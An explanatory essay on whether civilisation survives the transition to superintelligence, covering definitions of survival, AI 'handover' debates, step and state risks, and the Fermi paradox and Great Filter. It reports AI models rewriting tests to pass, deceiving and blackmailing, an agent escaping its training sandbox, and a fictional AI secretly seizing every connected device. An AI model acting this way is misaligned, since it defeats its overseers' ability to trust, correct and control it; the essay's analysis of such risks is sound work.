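# Conditions for civilisational survival through the transition to superintelligence

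## What counts as survival, and what has to be survived

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, including science, strategy and persuasion. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying to, and experts disagree about whether humanity would survive its arrival. The transition is the dangerous period that begins when AI can do most AI research and ends when the effects of superintelligence have settled.

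In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opened his 20,000-word essay *The Adolescence of Technology* with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*. An international panel is interviewing an astronomer, who has picked up the first radio signal from an alien civilisation, for the job of meeting the aliens. Asked what she would ask them if she had only one question, she says she would ask how they survived their “technological adolescence” without destroying themselves. Amodei wrote that he wished humanity had the aliens' answer. His own company is building the technology he warns about. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, read the essay as marketing as well as warning, because its remedies fit Anthropic's existing brand, though Kahn did not think Amodei insincere.

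Amodei sets out the danger with a thought experiment. Suppose that around 2027 a country of 50 million people appears, each of them more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, and that it takes ten cognitive actions for every one that the rest of the world can take. A national security adviser would have five worries:

- Autonomy risks: the country has goals of its own, perhaps hostile ones, and could dominate the world through weapons, cyber operations, influence or manufacturing.
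- Misuse for destruction: the country does as it is told, and terrorists do the telling.
- Misuse for seizing power: a dictator or a rogue company controls the country and uses it to rule everyone else.
- Economic disruption: the country trades peacefully, but causes mass unemployment or concentrates wealth to an extreme degree.
- Indirect effects: the new technology changes the world so fast that societies lose their stability.

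These dangers threaten survival in different ways. A hostile AI or an engineered plague could end human history, and a dictatorship backed by AI might never fall. Mass unemployment would do great harm, but a society can recover from it. It threatens survival mainly if it cripples governments while they still have to deal with the larger dangers. Amodei thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.

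### The terms

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as AI “vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks”. AI already has such an advantage in the board game Go, where, as Bensinger and colleagues recount, programs went within about a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. A superintelligence would have a similar advantage in research, diplomacy and war.

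The idea of superintelligence may not be coherent, because intelligence consists of many abilities, which may not add up to a single quantity that one system has more of than another. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) discusses this doubt and cites a reply from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a being that had ordinary human thoughts a trillion times faster would be superior in a clear sense. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had earlier called mere speed "weak superhumanity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), and expected something stranger. He suggested that a dog's mind running very fast might never arrive at one human insight, even after a thousand years of dog time.

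The doubt matters less for survival than it seems to, since AI might threaten humanity well short of superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues argue that systems of roughly human intelligence could do so. The "powerful AI" that worries Amodei would run as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed and able to cooperate with the others. Together they could be dangerous even if no single copy had godlike abilities.

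By December 2026 AI had done things that the best humans had failed to do, though not in every field. A research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a question open since 2008 about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Jack Clark reports that the system had a complete proof on the third day of the run, and that Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) reports that AI systems had also found critical flaws in core internet infrastructure, a wave of discoveries that some people call "Black October". *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays an appeal in early December from the US government and eight large technology companies for a rapid change to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. It also describes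 the newest leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. AI was already writing much of the code for its own successors, but it was not superintelligence, which would have to surpass people in nearly every field.

Alignment means that an AI system has goals that lead it to act as its developers or humanity would want, including when it could do otherwise. If a programmer asks a model to make a piece of software pass its tests, an aligned model repairs the software, while a misaligned one might rewrite the tests and get the same score. According to Amodei, developers have already seen models cheat by hacking software environments, as well as engage in deception and blackmail. The definition includes “when it could do otherwise” because good behaviour during testing proves little by itself. Models behave differently in different circumstances,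 as Amodei notes, so a fault that arises in training may stay hidden until the model is deployed.

Oversight is the human ability to detect and stop an AI system that is acting against human interests, whatever its goals are. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an AI agent at OpenAI escaped its sandbox, the closed-off computing environment for its training. The company says it then paused the training and testing of its most capable models. People noticed the escape and could still switch things off. But humans could fail to detect a system that hides its actions well, or fail to stop one that can resist being switched off.

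An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes and humans cannot reverse it. None has occurred, but joec's short story *I Did This Without Your Knowledge* (2026) depicts one. A teenager wakes to find messages on his phone from an AI that controls every internet-connected device on Earth. The AI tells him that his family is safe, that it is now responsible for the planet, and that it can knock anyone unconscious instantly. It would like to hire people at high wages, with no penalty for declining.

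### Which futures count as survival

Suppose that the AI in the story keeps its word and rules kindly for ever. Has humanity survived?

Cappelen and colleagues distinguish four outcomes. In extinction, human life ends. In near-extinction, the population falls drastically and stays low for thousands of years. In loss of autonomy, AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. In loss of control, AI systems hold political power over humanity but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. They count the first three as failing to survive, and loss of control alone as survival. Their time frame is a few thousand years. They invite readers to substitute other definitions, but note that a stricter definition of doom makes doom less probable.

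On this scheme, whether humanity survives under the kindly AI depends on private life. Humanity has lost control but survived if people still choose their work, their partners and their beliefs, and has not survived if the AI makes every important choice. But the phrase about controlling one's own destiny is ambiguous. A population that is free in private life but can never again change its government controls its destiny in one sense and not in another, so the distinction between loss of autonomy and loss of control is unclear here.

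A definition that emphasises permanence is easier to apply. Humanity survives if it avoids extinction, near-extinction and the permanent loss of its ability to shape its own future. People can correct a bad arrangement as long as they can still get out of it. This definition also covers a human dictator who uses obedient AI to hold power permanently, a future that the four outcomes omit because they concern rule by AI systems. The table compares the verdicts.

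| Future | If only extinction is failure | Cappelen and colleagues | If permanent loss of humanity's say is also failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-made plague leaves a few million people for thousands of years | Survival | Failure | Failure |
| An AI rules permanently; people run their private lives | Survival | Survival | Failure |
| An AI rules permanently and makes every important choice | Survival | Failure | Failure |
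| AI runs the government; voters can dismiss it | Survival | Survival | Survival |
| A dictator with obedient AI rules permanently | Survival | Outside the four outcomes | Failure |

How forecasters define survival can affect their estimates more than any other disagreement. Two forecasters might both give a 10 per cent chance of extinction, 50 per cent of permanent but gentle AI rule and 40 per cent of continued human control. If one counts AI rule as survival and the other doesn't, the first will report a 90 per cent chance of survival and the second 40 per cent.

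Some people would consider rule by a gentle AI a success. In San Francisco, the idea that humanity should entrust the direction of its future to an AI it believes to be benevolent is called handover, or “handoverism”. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the essayist Scott Alexander, who, once people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, would let it choose its own direction and humanity's, and tell it to “please arrange the world as you see fit”. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that handover was not their preferred outcome, but was much better than everyone dying.

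Teslo's objection is partly about consent. It is hard to see what democracy would mean under such a ruler, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. Teslo also asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. Better science might answer that question, but it could not replace consent. Because full handover is irreversible, even someone who likes the idea has a reason to keep any handover revocable while any uncertainty about the AI's goals remains.

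In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. They want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, but Constantin points out that they do not say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies respect it. Amodei has also rejected the handover label, but Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks the label is a fair inference from Amodei's writing and from what other Anthropic leaders have said more openly.

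Ball, an OpenAI executive, told a Harvard audience that his industry largely accepts a future in which AI takes increasing control of governments and companies (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He said people accept this future because they feel it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that every alternative proposed so far, except not building superintelligence at all, is either worse than handing control to AI or too unstable to last. If this is right, a civilisation that insists on keeping a say in its future has far fewer routes to survival than one that would accept benevolent AI rule. But the argument rests on the lack of a good plan, so a good plan would overturn it.

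### Step risks and state risks

Bostrom distinguishes risks by how they depend on time. A civilisation faces a step risk once, at a transition, and the size of the risk depends little on how long the transition takes. A state risk, such as living with nuclear arsenals, lasts as long as some condition does, so exposure grows every year. The clearest step risk in the transition to superintelligence is the critical try, the first deployment of an AI system capable of taking over, after which a mistake cannot be corrected.

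Let *p* be the step risk and *h* the hazard rate of the state, meaning the probability per year of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. The chance of living through *T* years in the state and then the step is

(1 − *p*) × e^(−*hT*).

The formula shows when delay improves the odds of survival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the step risk today is 20 per cent, that the world without superintelligence carries a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, and that a superintelligence safely in place would remove that hazard. Waiting twenty years adds about 2 per cent in background risk, so it is worth doing if researchers can use the time to bring the step risk below about 18.4 per cent, which is only a small reduction. With a background hazard of 1 per cent a year, the step risk would have to fall below about 2.3 per cent.

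According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom does not welcome faster progress in computer hardware, in large part because he thinks the state risks of the world before AI are low relative to the step risk from AI. The guide also records disagreements from Kenzi Amodei, who brings up the Great Filter, meaning whatever makes it very improbable that dead matter becomes a civilisation visible across space. If civilisations at humanity's stage usually die of something other than AI, waiting is more dangerous than Bostrom thinks.

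The transition involves both step risks and state risks. A critical try is a step risk, while the danger that terrorists or a dictator might use Amodei's obedient "country of mercenaries" is a state risk, because it persists for as long as they can get access. Many small step risks also add up to something like a state risk. If each new generation of AI carried an independent 1 per cent chance of disaster, a civilisation would have only about a 60 per cent chance of getting through fifty generations. A safe first superintelligence is therefore enough for survival only if its arrival also reduces the later risks.

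### Necessary, sufficient and substitutable conditions

A condition is necessary if survival is impossible without it, and sufficient if it ensures survival whatever else happens. It is substitutable if something else could replace it. People who argue about AI often treat substitutable conditions as necessary. Cappelen and colleagues describe four "survival stories" (a technical plateau, a ban, alignment, oversight), any one of which would be enough to prevent AI systems from destroying humanity. On their account, even if alignment were proved impossible, humanity could still survive through a ban, for example.

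Amodei's five worries combine in the opposite way, since dealing with one does not remove the others. Perfect alignment to a developer's wishes would remove the autonomy risk but would not stop a developer who wished to be dictator. Alignment can therefore be enough to prevent destruction by AI systems with their own goals without ensuring that civilisation survives the transition.

Whether a condition is necessary or sufficient can also change over time. Until someone builds AI powerful enough to destroy humanity, neither alignment nor oversight is necessary, because development might stop. After that, at least one of them is. A ban that held for ten years could give researchers the time to make alignment work, even though it would not itself secure survival over thousands of years. In that case, neither the ban nor the research would have been enough alone.

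## Whether survival is rare: what the absence of visible aliens can tell us

If other civilisations have already been through the transition, their record would show how often a civilisation meets the conditions for survival. Humanity has no such record, because astronomers have never found another civilisation. But the universe is so large and old that their failure to find one is itself evidence, and some writers have concluded from it that technological civilisations usually die out early, perhaps because of AI.

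The puzzle goes back to 1950, when the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where everybody was. The Galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars, so even if intelligence is unlikely to arise near any one of them, it ought to have arisen many times. In 1975 Michael Hart calculated that probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light could spread through the whole Galaxy in 650,000 to 2 million years (Centauri Dreams, *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem*, 2026). The Galaxy is about 10 billion years old, and a civilisation that set out 100 million years ago would have had time to get everywhere, yet there is no sign of one here.

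### The lifetime term and the Great Filter

Astronomers usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors. The first six are the rate at which stars form, the fraction with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, and the fractions of those planets that go on to develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology. Together they give a birth rate *B*, the number of new detectable civilisations per year. The seventh factor, *L*, is the average number of years for which a civilisation stays detectable. The number in the Galaxy at any one time is then

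*N* = *B* × *L*.

If one civilisation appears in the Galaxy every century and each lasts 10,000 years, about a hundred exist at any moment. If each lasts only 100 years, about one does. A nearly empty Galaxy could therefore mean that civilisations rarely arise or that they don't last long.

*L* measures how long a civilisation stays detectable, which can differ from how long it survives. That period ends if a thriving civilisation switches from radio masts to cables, but continues if an AI kills its makers and goes on transmitting.

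Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, asked what stops dead matter from turning into a civilisation that spreads across the universe. He listed nine steps: a suitable star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present stage, and an explosion of colonisation. As far as anyone can see, nothing around the billion trillion stars in view has completed all nine, so at least one step must be far harder than it looks. The Great Filter is the combined improbability of the steps. Humanity has already been lucky if most of that improbability lies in the biological steps, but should expect to fail if most of it lies between the present stage and colonisation. On this reasoning, the easier it was for life to get as far as humanity, the worse humanity's prospects are.

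The Great Filter is too large for any ordinary catastrophe to explain. Hanson (1996), replying by email to a suggestion that the filter might involve AI, wrote that a filter ahead of humanity would leave us about one chance in 10^20 of starting a wave of colonisation. Two years later, Hanson considered it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage escapes nuclear war or ecological collapse. Even that would leave a factor of 10^14 unexplained.

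He himself guessed that most of the filter was in the past. He assumed about nine hard biological steps that would each take 30 billion years on average, one suitable star in every hundred, and a 1 per cent chance that humanity neither destroys itself nor permanently bans colonisation. Because a permanent ban counts as failure, passing the filter is different from surviving. People who lived well on Earth for ever would survive without passing the filter, while an AI that exterminated its makers and colonised the Galaxy would pass it.

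### Garrett's case for AI as the filter

The best-known version of the claim that AI is the filter is in Garrett (2024), *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*. The paper assumes that other technical civilisations arise and that all of them develop AI early on. It argues that the danger begins before superintelligence, when rival groups build AI into their weapons and its rapid decisions could escalate a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both the civilisation and its AI. Later, a superintelligence might regard its makers as a nuisance that uses up energy and space, and get rid of them, for instance with an engineered virus.

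Garrett thinks a civilisation spread over several planets would be safer, because if one planet fell, others could survive and learn from the disaster. Remote outposts could also be used to test dangerous AI. But AI improves much faster than space travel, because it depends mostly on computation, while settling planets is limited by energy, materials and the human body. He expects every civilisation to face this mismatch, and nearly all to meet disaster before they settle a second planet. He therefore estimates *L* at about 100 to 200 years.

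Garrett estimates that the astronomical factors in the Drake equation multiply to about 0.1 a year. He adopts an optimistic 0.1 for life, intelligence and technology combined, so one civilisation arises per century and *N* is about 0.01 × *L*. If *L* is 100 to 200 years, the Galaxy holds one or two communicating civilisations at a time. Radio telescopes cover only a small patch of sky at once, so they would very probably miss them, which is consistent with searches having found none. Garrett concludes that humanity urgently needs to regulate AI and speed up the settlement of other planets.

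The optimistic value of 0.1 matters a great deal. Garrett himself notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If the true value is a million times smaller, *N* is 10^−8 × *L*, and the Galaxy would hold about one civilisation at a time even if each lasted a hundred million years. We could then explain the silence without AI.

Failed searches also give little support to Garrett's nearly empty Galaxy. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives the probability that a search of *K* stars finds nothing as (1 − *N*/300 billion)^*K*, where *N* is the number of the Galaxy's 300 billion stars that have civilisations. For a search of 1,000 stars, this is practically 1 if there are two civilisations and about 97 per cent if there are ten million. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.03, meaning that finding nothing is about 1.03 times as probable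 in Garrett's Galaxy as in one with ten million civilisations. The evidence would be weaker still if the search could miss civilisations around the stars it examined.

Garrett also needs the disaster to be almost universal, because *L* is an average and a few long-lived civilisations can raise it greatly. Suppose that 99 per cent of civilisations die after 150 years and 1 per cent last a million. The average is then about 10,000 years, and at Garrett's birth rate about a hundred civilisations would exist at a time. If the 1 per cent last a billion years, the number rises to about 100,000. Garrett expects near-universal failure because AI outpaces space travel on Earth, but Earth is only one case.

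It is also unclear why other planets would be a refuge. Distance protects people from a virus or a nuclear war, but a hostile superintelligence could follow them. Garrett concedes that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the Galaxy. His critics use this concession against him.

### Why an AI that kills its makers makes a poor filter

Gregory Lewis's essay *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI is "unfriendly AI") builds on a passing remark by Hanson that the disaster awaiting civilisations can't be a hostile superintelligence, because that ought to be visible. An AI that destroyed its makers to use their planet's resources would have the same reason to use the next planet's. It would itself be the expanding, lasting life that nobody observes. If AIs had killed most earlier civilisations, astronomers should see those AIs at work, or humanity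 should already be dead.

Lewis argues that the more confident you are that AI takeover is the main danger, the more you should think that the filter lies behind us, since otherwise we would see takeovers throughout the sky. For the same reason, the more confident you are that the filter lies ahead, the less likely you should think it is to consist of AI takeover. This doesn't show that AI is safe. Lewis gives the example of a planet with one chance in a googol (10^100) of producing intelligent life, which then has one chance in ten of surviving the arrival of superintelligence. The danger would then be severe, even though the sky would look the same as it does now.

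The objection assumes that a victorious AI expands, but it might not. Someone commenting on Lewis's essay suggests that an AI might "wirehead", meaning it would give itself its reward signal directly and want nothing more. The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio, whom *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* quotes and disputes, write that posthuman evolution "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all", because natural selection will no longer drive it. That is plausible for one AI, but AI can be the filter only if nearly all AIs behave this way. *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion* argues that alien AIs explain the silence only if they destroy themselves or decline to expand every time. Even an AI indifferent to the outside world may expand. Hanson pointed out that beings absorbed in virtual reality would still want matter and energy to run better computers, and would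 spread out as insurance against local disasters.

Or the AI might be destroyed along with its makers, as in Garrett's nuclear war. AI could then still be the filter, but the danger would be war rather than AI takeover, because an AI that starts a war and cannot keep its own power stations running afterwards has not taken over. Such wars would also have to happen nearly everywhere and leave no remnant able to rebuild in the next few million years.

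A third reply, also from the comments on Lewis's essay, is that an expanding AI might arrive almost as soon as its light does. A seed travelling at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light takes only about 100 years longer than light to cross the Galaxy. Civilisations in its path get a century's warning at most, so nearly all those that still exist see an empty sky. An answer in the same discussion was that this explains why nobody sees the expansion coming, but not why it hasn't already reached us. Many stars are billions of years older than the Sun. If expanding AIs were common, one of them should have taken the Earth long before there were people on it, and most civilisations that see empty skies should have arisen much earlier than ours. The reply therefore works only if expanding AIs are rare enough that none has reached this region yet.

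In May 2026, the astrophysicist Sergey Popov argued that civilisations will hand more and more of their large decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would drop galactic expansion if the main motives for it were prestige and romance. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) accepts this argument against building empires but not against making backups. A single catastrophe could destroy a civilisation that lives in one place, so Ivliev proposes that it will send out copies of its knowledge if *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the probability of such a catastrophe per billion years, *V* is the value the civilisation puts on its own continuation, and *c* is the cost of the programme. The cost looks tiny. A 10-kilogram probe at 1 per cent of light speed carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy and could cross the Galaxy in about ten million years.

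The inequality omits the risk that a distant copy changes its goals and comes back as a rival, which an AI might take seriously. But an explanation of the silence has to cover every civilisation, so Ivliev only needs some of them to accept this risk.

Expansion by such probes would be hard to detect, because the machines would be small, use little power and lie dormant for long periods, and they would not dismantle planets or wrap stars in solar collectors. Ivliev nevertheless doubts that the Galaxy is full of such probes, and thinks it simpler to suppose that no old civilisation near enough to reach us ever became able to run a self-extending industry in space. Reaching that stage safely may be the hard part, and Ivliev counts AI alignment among the difficulties.

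The possibility of quiet expansion weakens Lewis's objection but doesn't restore Garrett's conclusion. An AI that killed its makers and then spread thinly as dormant probes could have escaped notice, but so could a civilisation that survived and spread the same way.

### How many civilisations to expect

All these arguments depend on the assumption that there should have been many civilisations. Sandberg and colleagues argue that we aren't entitled to expect this. They criticise the practice of using a single best guess for each factor in the Drake equation, and illustrate the problem with a toy example of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If you set every factor to the midpoint, 0.1, a star has a one in a billion chance of producing a civilisation, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations, and the probability of an empty galaxy is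 about 4 in 10^44. If you instead draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because several factors are sometimes low together, which the single guesses don't account for.

The real uncertainties are far larger. The largest is about how often life starts, for which the three researchers allow a range of 200 orders of magnitude. For *L* they allow anything from 100 years to 10 billion, with equal weight on each order of magnitude. The resulting mean is 27 million civilisations in the Galaxy, but the median is 0.32. Before considering any observations of the sky, these ranges imply a 52 per cent chance that humanity is alone in the Galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that it is alone in the observable universe. The lack of visible aliens raises the first figure to between 53 and 99.6 per cent, and the second to between 39 and 85 per cent. The low ends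 come from radio searches of nearby stars, and the high ends from the fact that nobody has settled this part of the Galaxy.

Their most important result for survival is that the silence lowers the median estimate of *L*, the lifetime of a civilisation, by a factor of about 2 at most. It lowers the median estimate of the fraction of planets with life much more, by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, depending on which evidence one uses. This is because learning that a product of several numbers is small mostly changes one's estimate of the least certain number, which here is the one for the origin of life. The silence therefore gives very little reason to think that civilisations are short-lived.

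The result depends on how little anyone knows about the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues say it would no longer hold if the uncertainty about the past steps shrank below about seven orders of magnitude. Their figure of 200 orders of magnitude comes partly from models in which large molecules have to assemble by chance, and they note that proteins fold quickly because evolution has shaped them to. Some unknown chemistry might likewise make it easy for the first cells to form.

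Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years, but this is only weak evidence that life starts easily. Hanson explains why with an analogy. Suppose you have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and they would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. You'll nearly always fail. But in the rare cases when you succeed, the two hardest locks take about 0.24 hours each, although one is ten times harder than the other. Similarly, anyone who asks how life began lives on a planet where every necessary step happened in time, so life could have appeared quickly there even if it would normally take far longer.

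### The grabby aliens model

If advanced life requires *n* hard steps, the chance that a planet completes them all within its lifetime *T* grows as *T*^*n*. With six steps, a planet that lasts ten times as long has a million times the chance. About 95 per cent of stars outlast the Sun, some lasting two thousand times as long, so advanced life should mostly appear in the distant future. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, calculate that more than 99 per cent of it should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Humanity's early appearance therefore needs an explanation.

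They answer that new civilisations face a deadline. In their account, some civilisations are "grabby", meaning that they expand fast, last a long time, visibly change the space they hold, and prevent others from arising there. Once grabby civilisations have filled the universe, no new civilisation can arise and see a sky without aliens, so every civilisation that does is early.

The model has three unknowns, each of which can be estimated from existing evidence. The timing of events in Earth's history gives the number of hard steps (3 to 12, with a middle estimate of 6). Treating today as a typical date for a grabby civilisation to begin gives the birth rate. The speed of expansion is estimated from the fact that we don't see any grabby civilisations. If they expanded slowly, they would appear as shapes in the sky larger than the full moon. Fast expanders close enough for their light to have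 reached us would mostly have arrived too, and humans would not exist. The model therefore puts the speed above half that of light. On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity's descendants could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

The absence of visible aliens is therefore compatible with expanding civilisations already filling half the universe, provided that they arise about once per million galaxies. The model's weak point is its premise that humanity appeared early. If nearly all planets around small, long-lived stars are uninhabitable, humanity is not especially early, and no deadline is needed to explain its timing. Hanson and colleagues reply that this objection assumes life can arise only in ways much like Earth's.

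For every grabby civilisation there may be many that never expand. Call this ratio *R*, so that a civilisation at humanity's stage has one chance in *R* of becoming grabby. If non-expanding civilisations last a million years, *R* must exceed about 10 million before we should expect another to be active in our Galaxy now, and 10,000 before we should expect there ever to have been one. Someone who expects the search for alien signals to succeed soon must therefore think humanity is very unlikely to expand. Respondents to a Twitter poll by one of the researchers were much more optimistic, with a median estimate of about 2.5 for humanity's *R*.

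But *R* concerns expansion, and the model doesn't depend on who expands. An AI that has replaced its makers counts as grabby, just as their descendants would. If *R* were 2.5, 40 per cent of civilisations at our stage would go on to fill galaxies, but any share of those, from none to all, could have survived the transition.

### Four hypotheses and one empty sky

A worked example makes the limits of the evidence easier to see. Take four hypotheses about the Galaxy:

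- Rarity: civilisations hardly ever arise, and humanity may be the first.
- Survivors: about a thousand have arisen early enough to reach Earth by now, and they typically survive and expand.
- Replacement: about a thousand have arisen, and AI typically replaces its makers and expands.
- Dead ends: about a thousand have arisen, and AI ends them and then goes quiet, because it dies or stays at home.

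This example puts the probability of a silent sky at 99 per cent under rarity and 90 per cent under dead ends, to allow for the occasional visible trace. Survivors and replacement each get 1 per cent, for the chance that every expansion has been too recent or too inconspicuous to notice. By Bayes' rule, the updated probability of each hypothesis is its prior probability times its probability of silence, divided by the sum of those products across all the hypotheses. The table shows the results for two people, one who starts with 20 per cent on dead ends and a sceptic who starts with 2 per cent. All the numbers, including these starting points, are invented.

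| Hypothesis | Chance of silence | First prior | After silence | Sceptic's prior | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity | 99% | 40% | 68.3% | 58% | 96.3% |
| Survivors | 1% | 20% | 0.3% | 20% | 0.3% |
| Replacement | 1% | 20% | 0.3% | 20% | 0.3% |
| Dead ends | 90% | 20% | 31.0% | 2% | 3.0% |

Silence nearly rules out both kinds of expander, but it barely helps us decide between rarity and dead ends, so it changes little about each person's view of whether AI usually silences civilisations. The sceptic also has a good case against dead ends, which predict silence only if almost all of the thousand civilisations fail to expand visibly. If each had just a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the probability of a silent sky would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. For at least an even chance of silence, each civilisation's chance of expanding visibly must be no more than about 1 in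 1,400.

The odds of survival against replacement started even and stayed even, and they would have stayed at three to one if they had started there. This follows from the structure of the problem, not from the invented numbers. Let each of *M* civilisations have a probability *e* of giving rise to a visible expansion, and let *s* be the share of expansions in which the makers are still alive and in charge. The probability of silence is (1 − *e*)^*M*, which does not depend on *s*. The absence of visible aliens can therefore show that expansion is rare, but it doesn't change our estimate of how often the makers survive when expansion does occur.

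The absence of visible aliens would be evidence for survival over replacement only if surviving civilisations were harder to see than AIs that had replaced their makers, perhaps because the survivors left most stars alone as nature reserves. If the chance of seeing no aliens were 5 per cent under survival and 1 per cent under replacement, for example, seeing none would multiply the odds of survival over replacement by five. But nobody has any evidence that survivors would be harder to see, and one can as easily imagine the reverse.

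The rarity hypothesis does best in both columns. If it is true, there are no other civilisations whose fate could serve as a guide, so any estimate of humanity's chance of surviving the transition has to come from evidence on Earth. The same method of likelihood ratios applies to that evidence.

### Survivors see only survival

Human history, the other record that people consult, is less reassuring than it seems. Humanity has lasted about 200,000 years, including eight decades with nuclear weapons, but if it had died out, nobody would be here to observe that. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that kill all observers. The anthropic shadow is the set of histories that nobody could observe.

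Their main example imagines a supervolcano with a 50 per cent chance of erupting in each period, where humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving an eruption. Eruptions are scarce in histories that still contain people, because an eruption usually kills everyone. Among periods that people survive, the fraction with an eruption is 0.05/(0.5 + 0.05), or one in eleven, while the true rate is 5.5 times as high. It seems to follow that survivors should revise their estimates of the eruption rate upwards.

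*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that survivors should not raise their estimate of a risk just because they could not have observed a history that killed them. It compares Jack, who lives on Earth after many generations and knows how often a volcano there has erupted, with Jill, who lives on Mars and knows the same facts. No eruption on Earth could have prevented Jill from existing, so she can treat the record like a series of coin tosses and take the observed frequency as her best estimate. Jack has all of Jill's evidence and also knows that he is Jack, but this extra fact is equally probable whether the volcano is violent or gentle, so he should reach the same estimate.

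The 5.5 figure correctly describes the record to expect if you know the true rate and that people survived. But someone inferring an unknown rate has to count the survival itself as evidence, and long survival strongly favours a low rate. According to Thomas, the two effects cancel. Thomas expects some readers to dispute whether Jill may reason as if tossing coins when the number of people who ever live depends on how the coins land.

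If Thomas is right, humanity's survival for 200,000 years is good evidence about steady dangers. It favours a natural extinction rate of one in 100 million per year over a rate of seven in 100,000 by about a million to one. But it provides almost no evidence about the critical try, because humanity has not yet deployed an AI able to take over.

A more troubling selection effect concerns where in the filter we are. Under the self-indication assumption, we should, other things equal, favour hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in our situation they imply. Suppose two universes have equally few expanding civilisations. In the first, an early filter stops nearly all planets before they get as far as ours. The second has a late filter, so planets like ours are plentiful but nearly all of them fail. The second universe contains many more observers in our situation, so the assumption favours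 it. Katja Grace made this argument for a late filter in work that Lewis recommends. In the grabby model, as Hanson and colleagues note, the assumption favours larger values of *R* in proportion to *R*. Someone who initially thought *R* = 10 and *R* = 10,000 equally likely would end up favouring 10,000 by a thousand to one, and would give humanity about one chance in 5,000 of expanding.

This changes the probabilities of all four hypotheses. Suppose there is one civilisation like ours if rarity is true, and a thousand under each of the other hypotheses. The sceptic who gave dead ends 3 per cent after seeing the silent sky must now raise that to about 80 per cent and lower rarity from 96 per cent to under 3. Survivors and replacement, still equally likely, rise to about 9 per cent each.

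The 80 per cent figure deserves little weight, because the whole change comes from the rule, which would have favoured the crowded Galaxy a thousand to one before anyone built a telescope. Many philosophers think that reaching such confidence without astronomical evidence is a reason to reject the rule. Others accept it because the alternatives also have strange consequences. Even if they are right, Lewis's point still applies, and the late filter that the rule favours cannot consist of AIs that expand in plain sight.

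### What astronomers could find

Finding life elsewhere would be bad news for our prospects, and it would be the most informative discovery likely to come soon. If Mars once had cells that arose independently of Earth's, the first biological steps must be fairly easy, and more of the filter would have to lie in later steps, possibly including some we have yet to take. Hanson notes that this holds only if the two origins were separate, since meteorites could have carried life from one planet to the other. Complex life would be worse news than simple life. A radio signal from a civilisation like ours would be worse still, because it would show that the whole path up to our stage is passable, and the nearer the source, the more such civilisations there must be. In the four-way example, any of these findings would shift probability away from rarity, mostly to dead ends.

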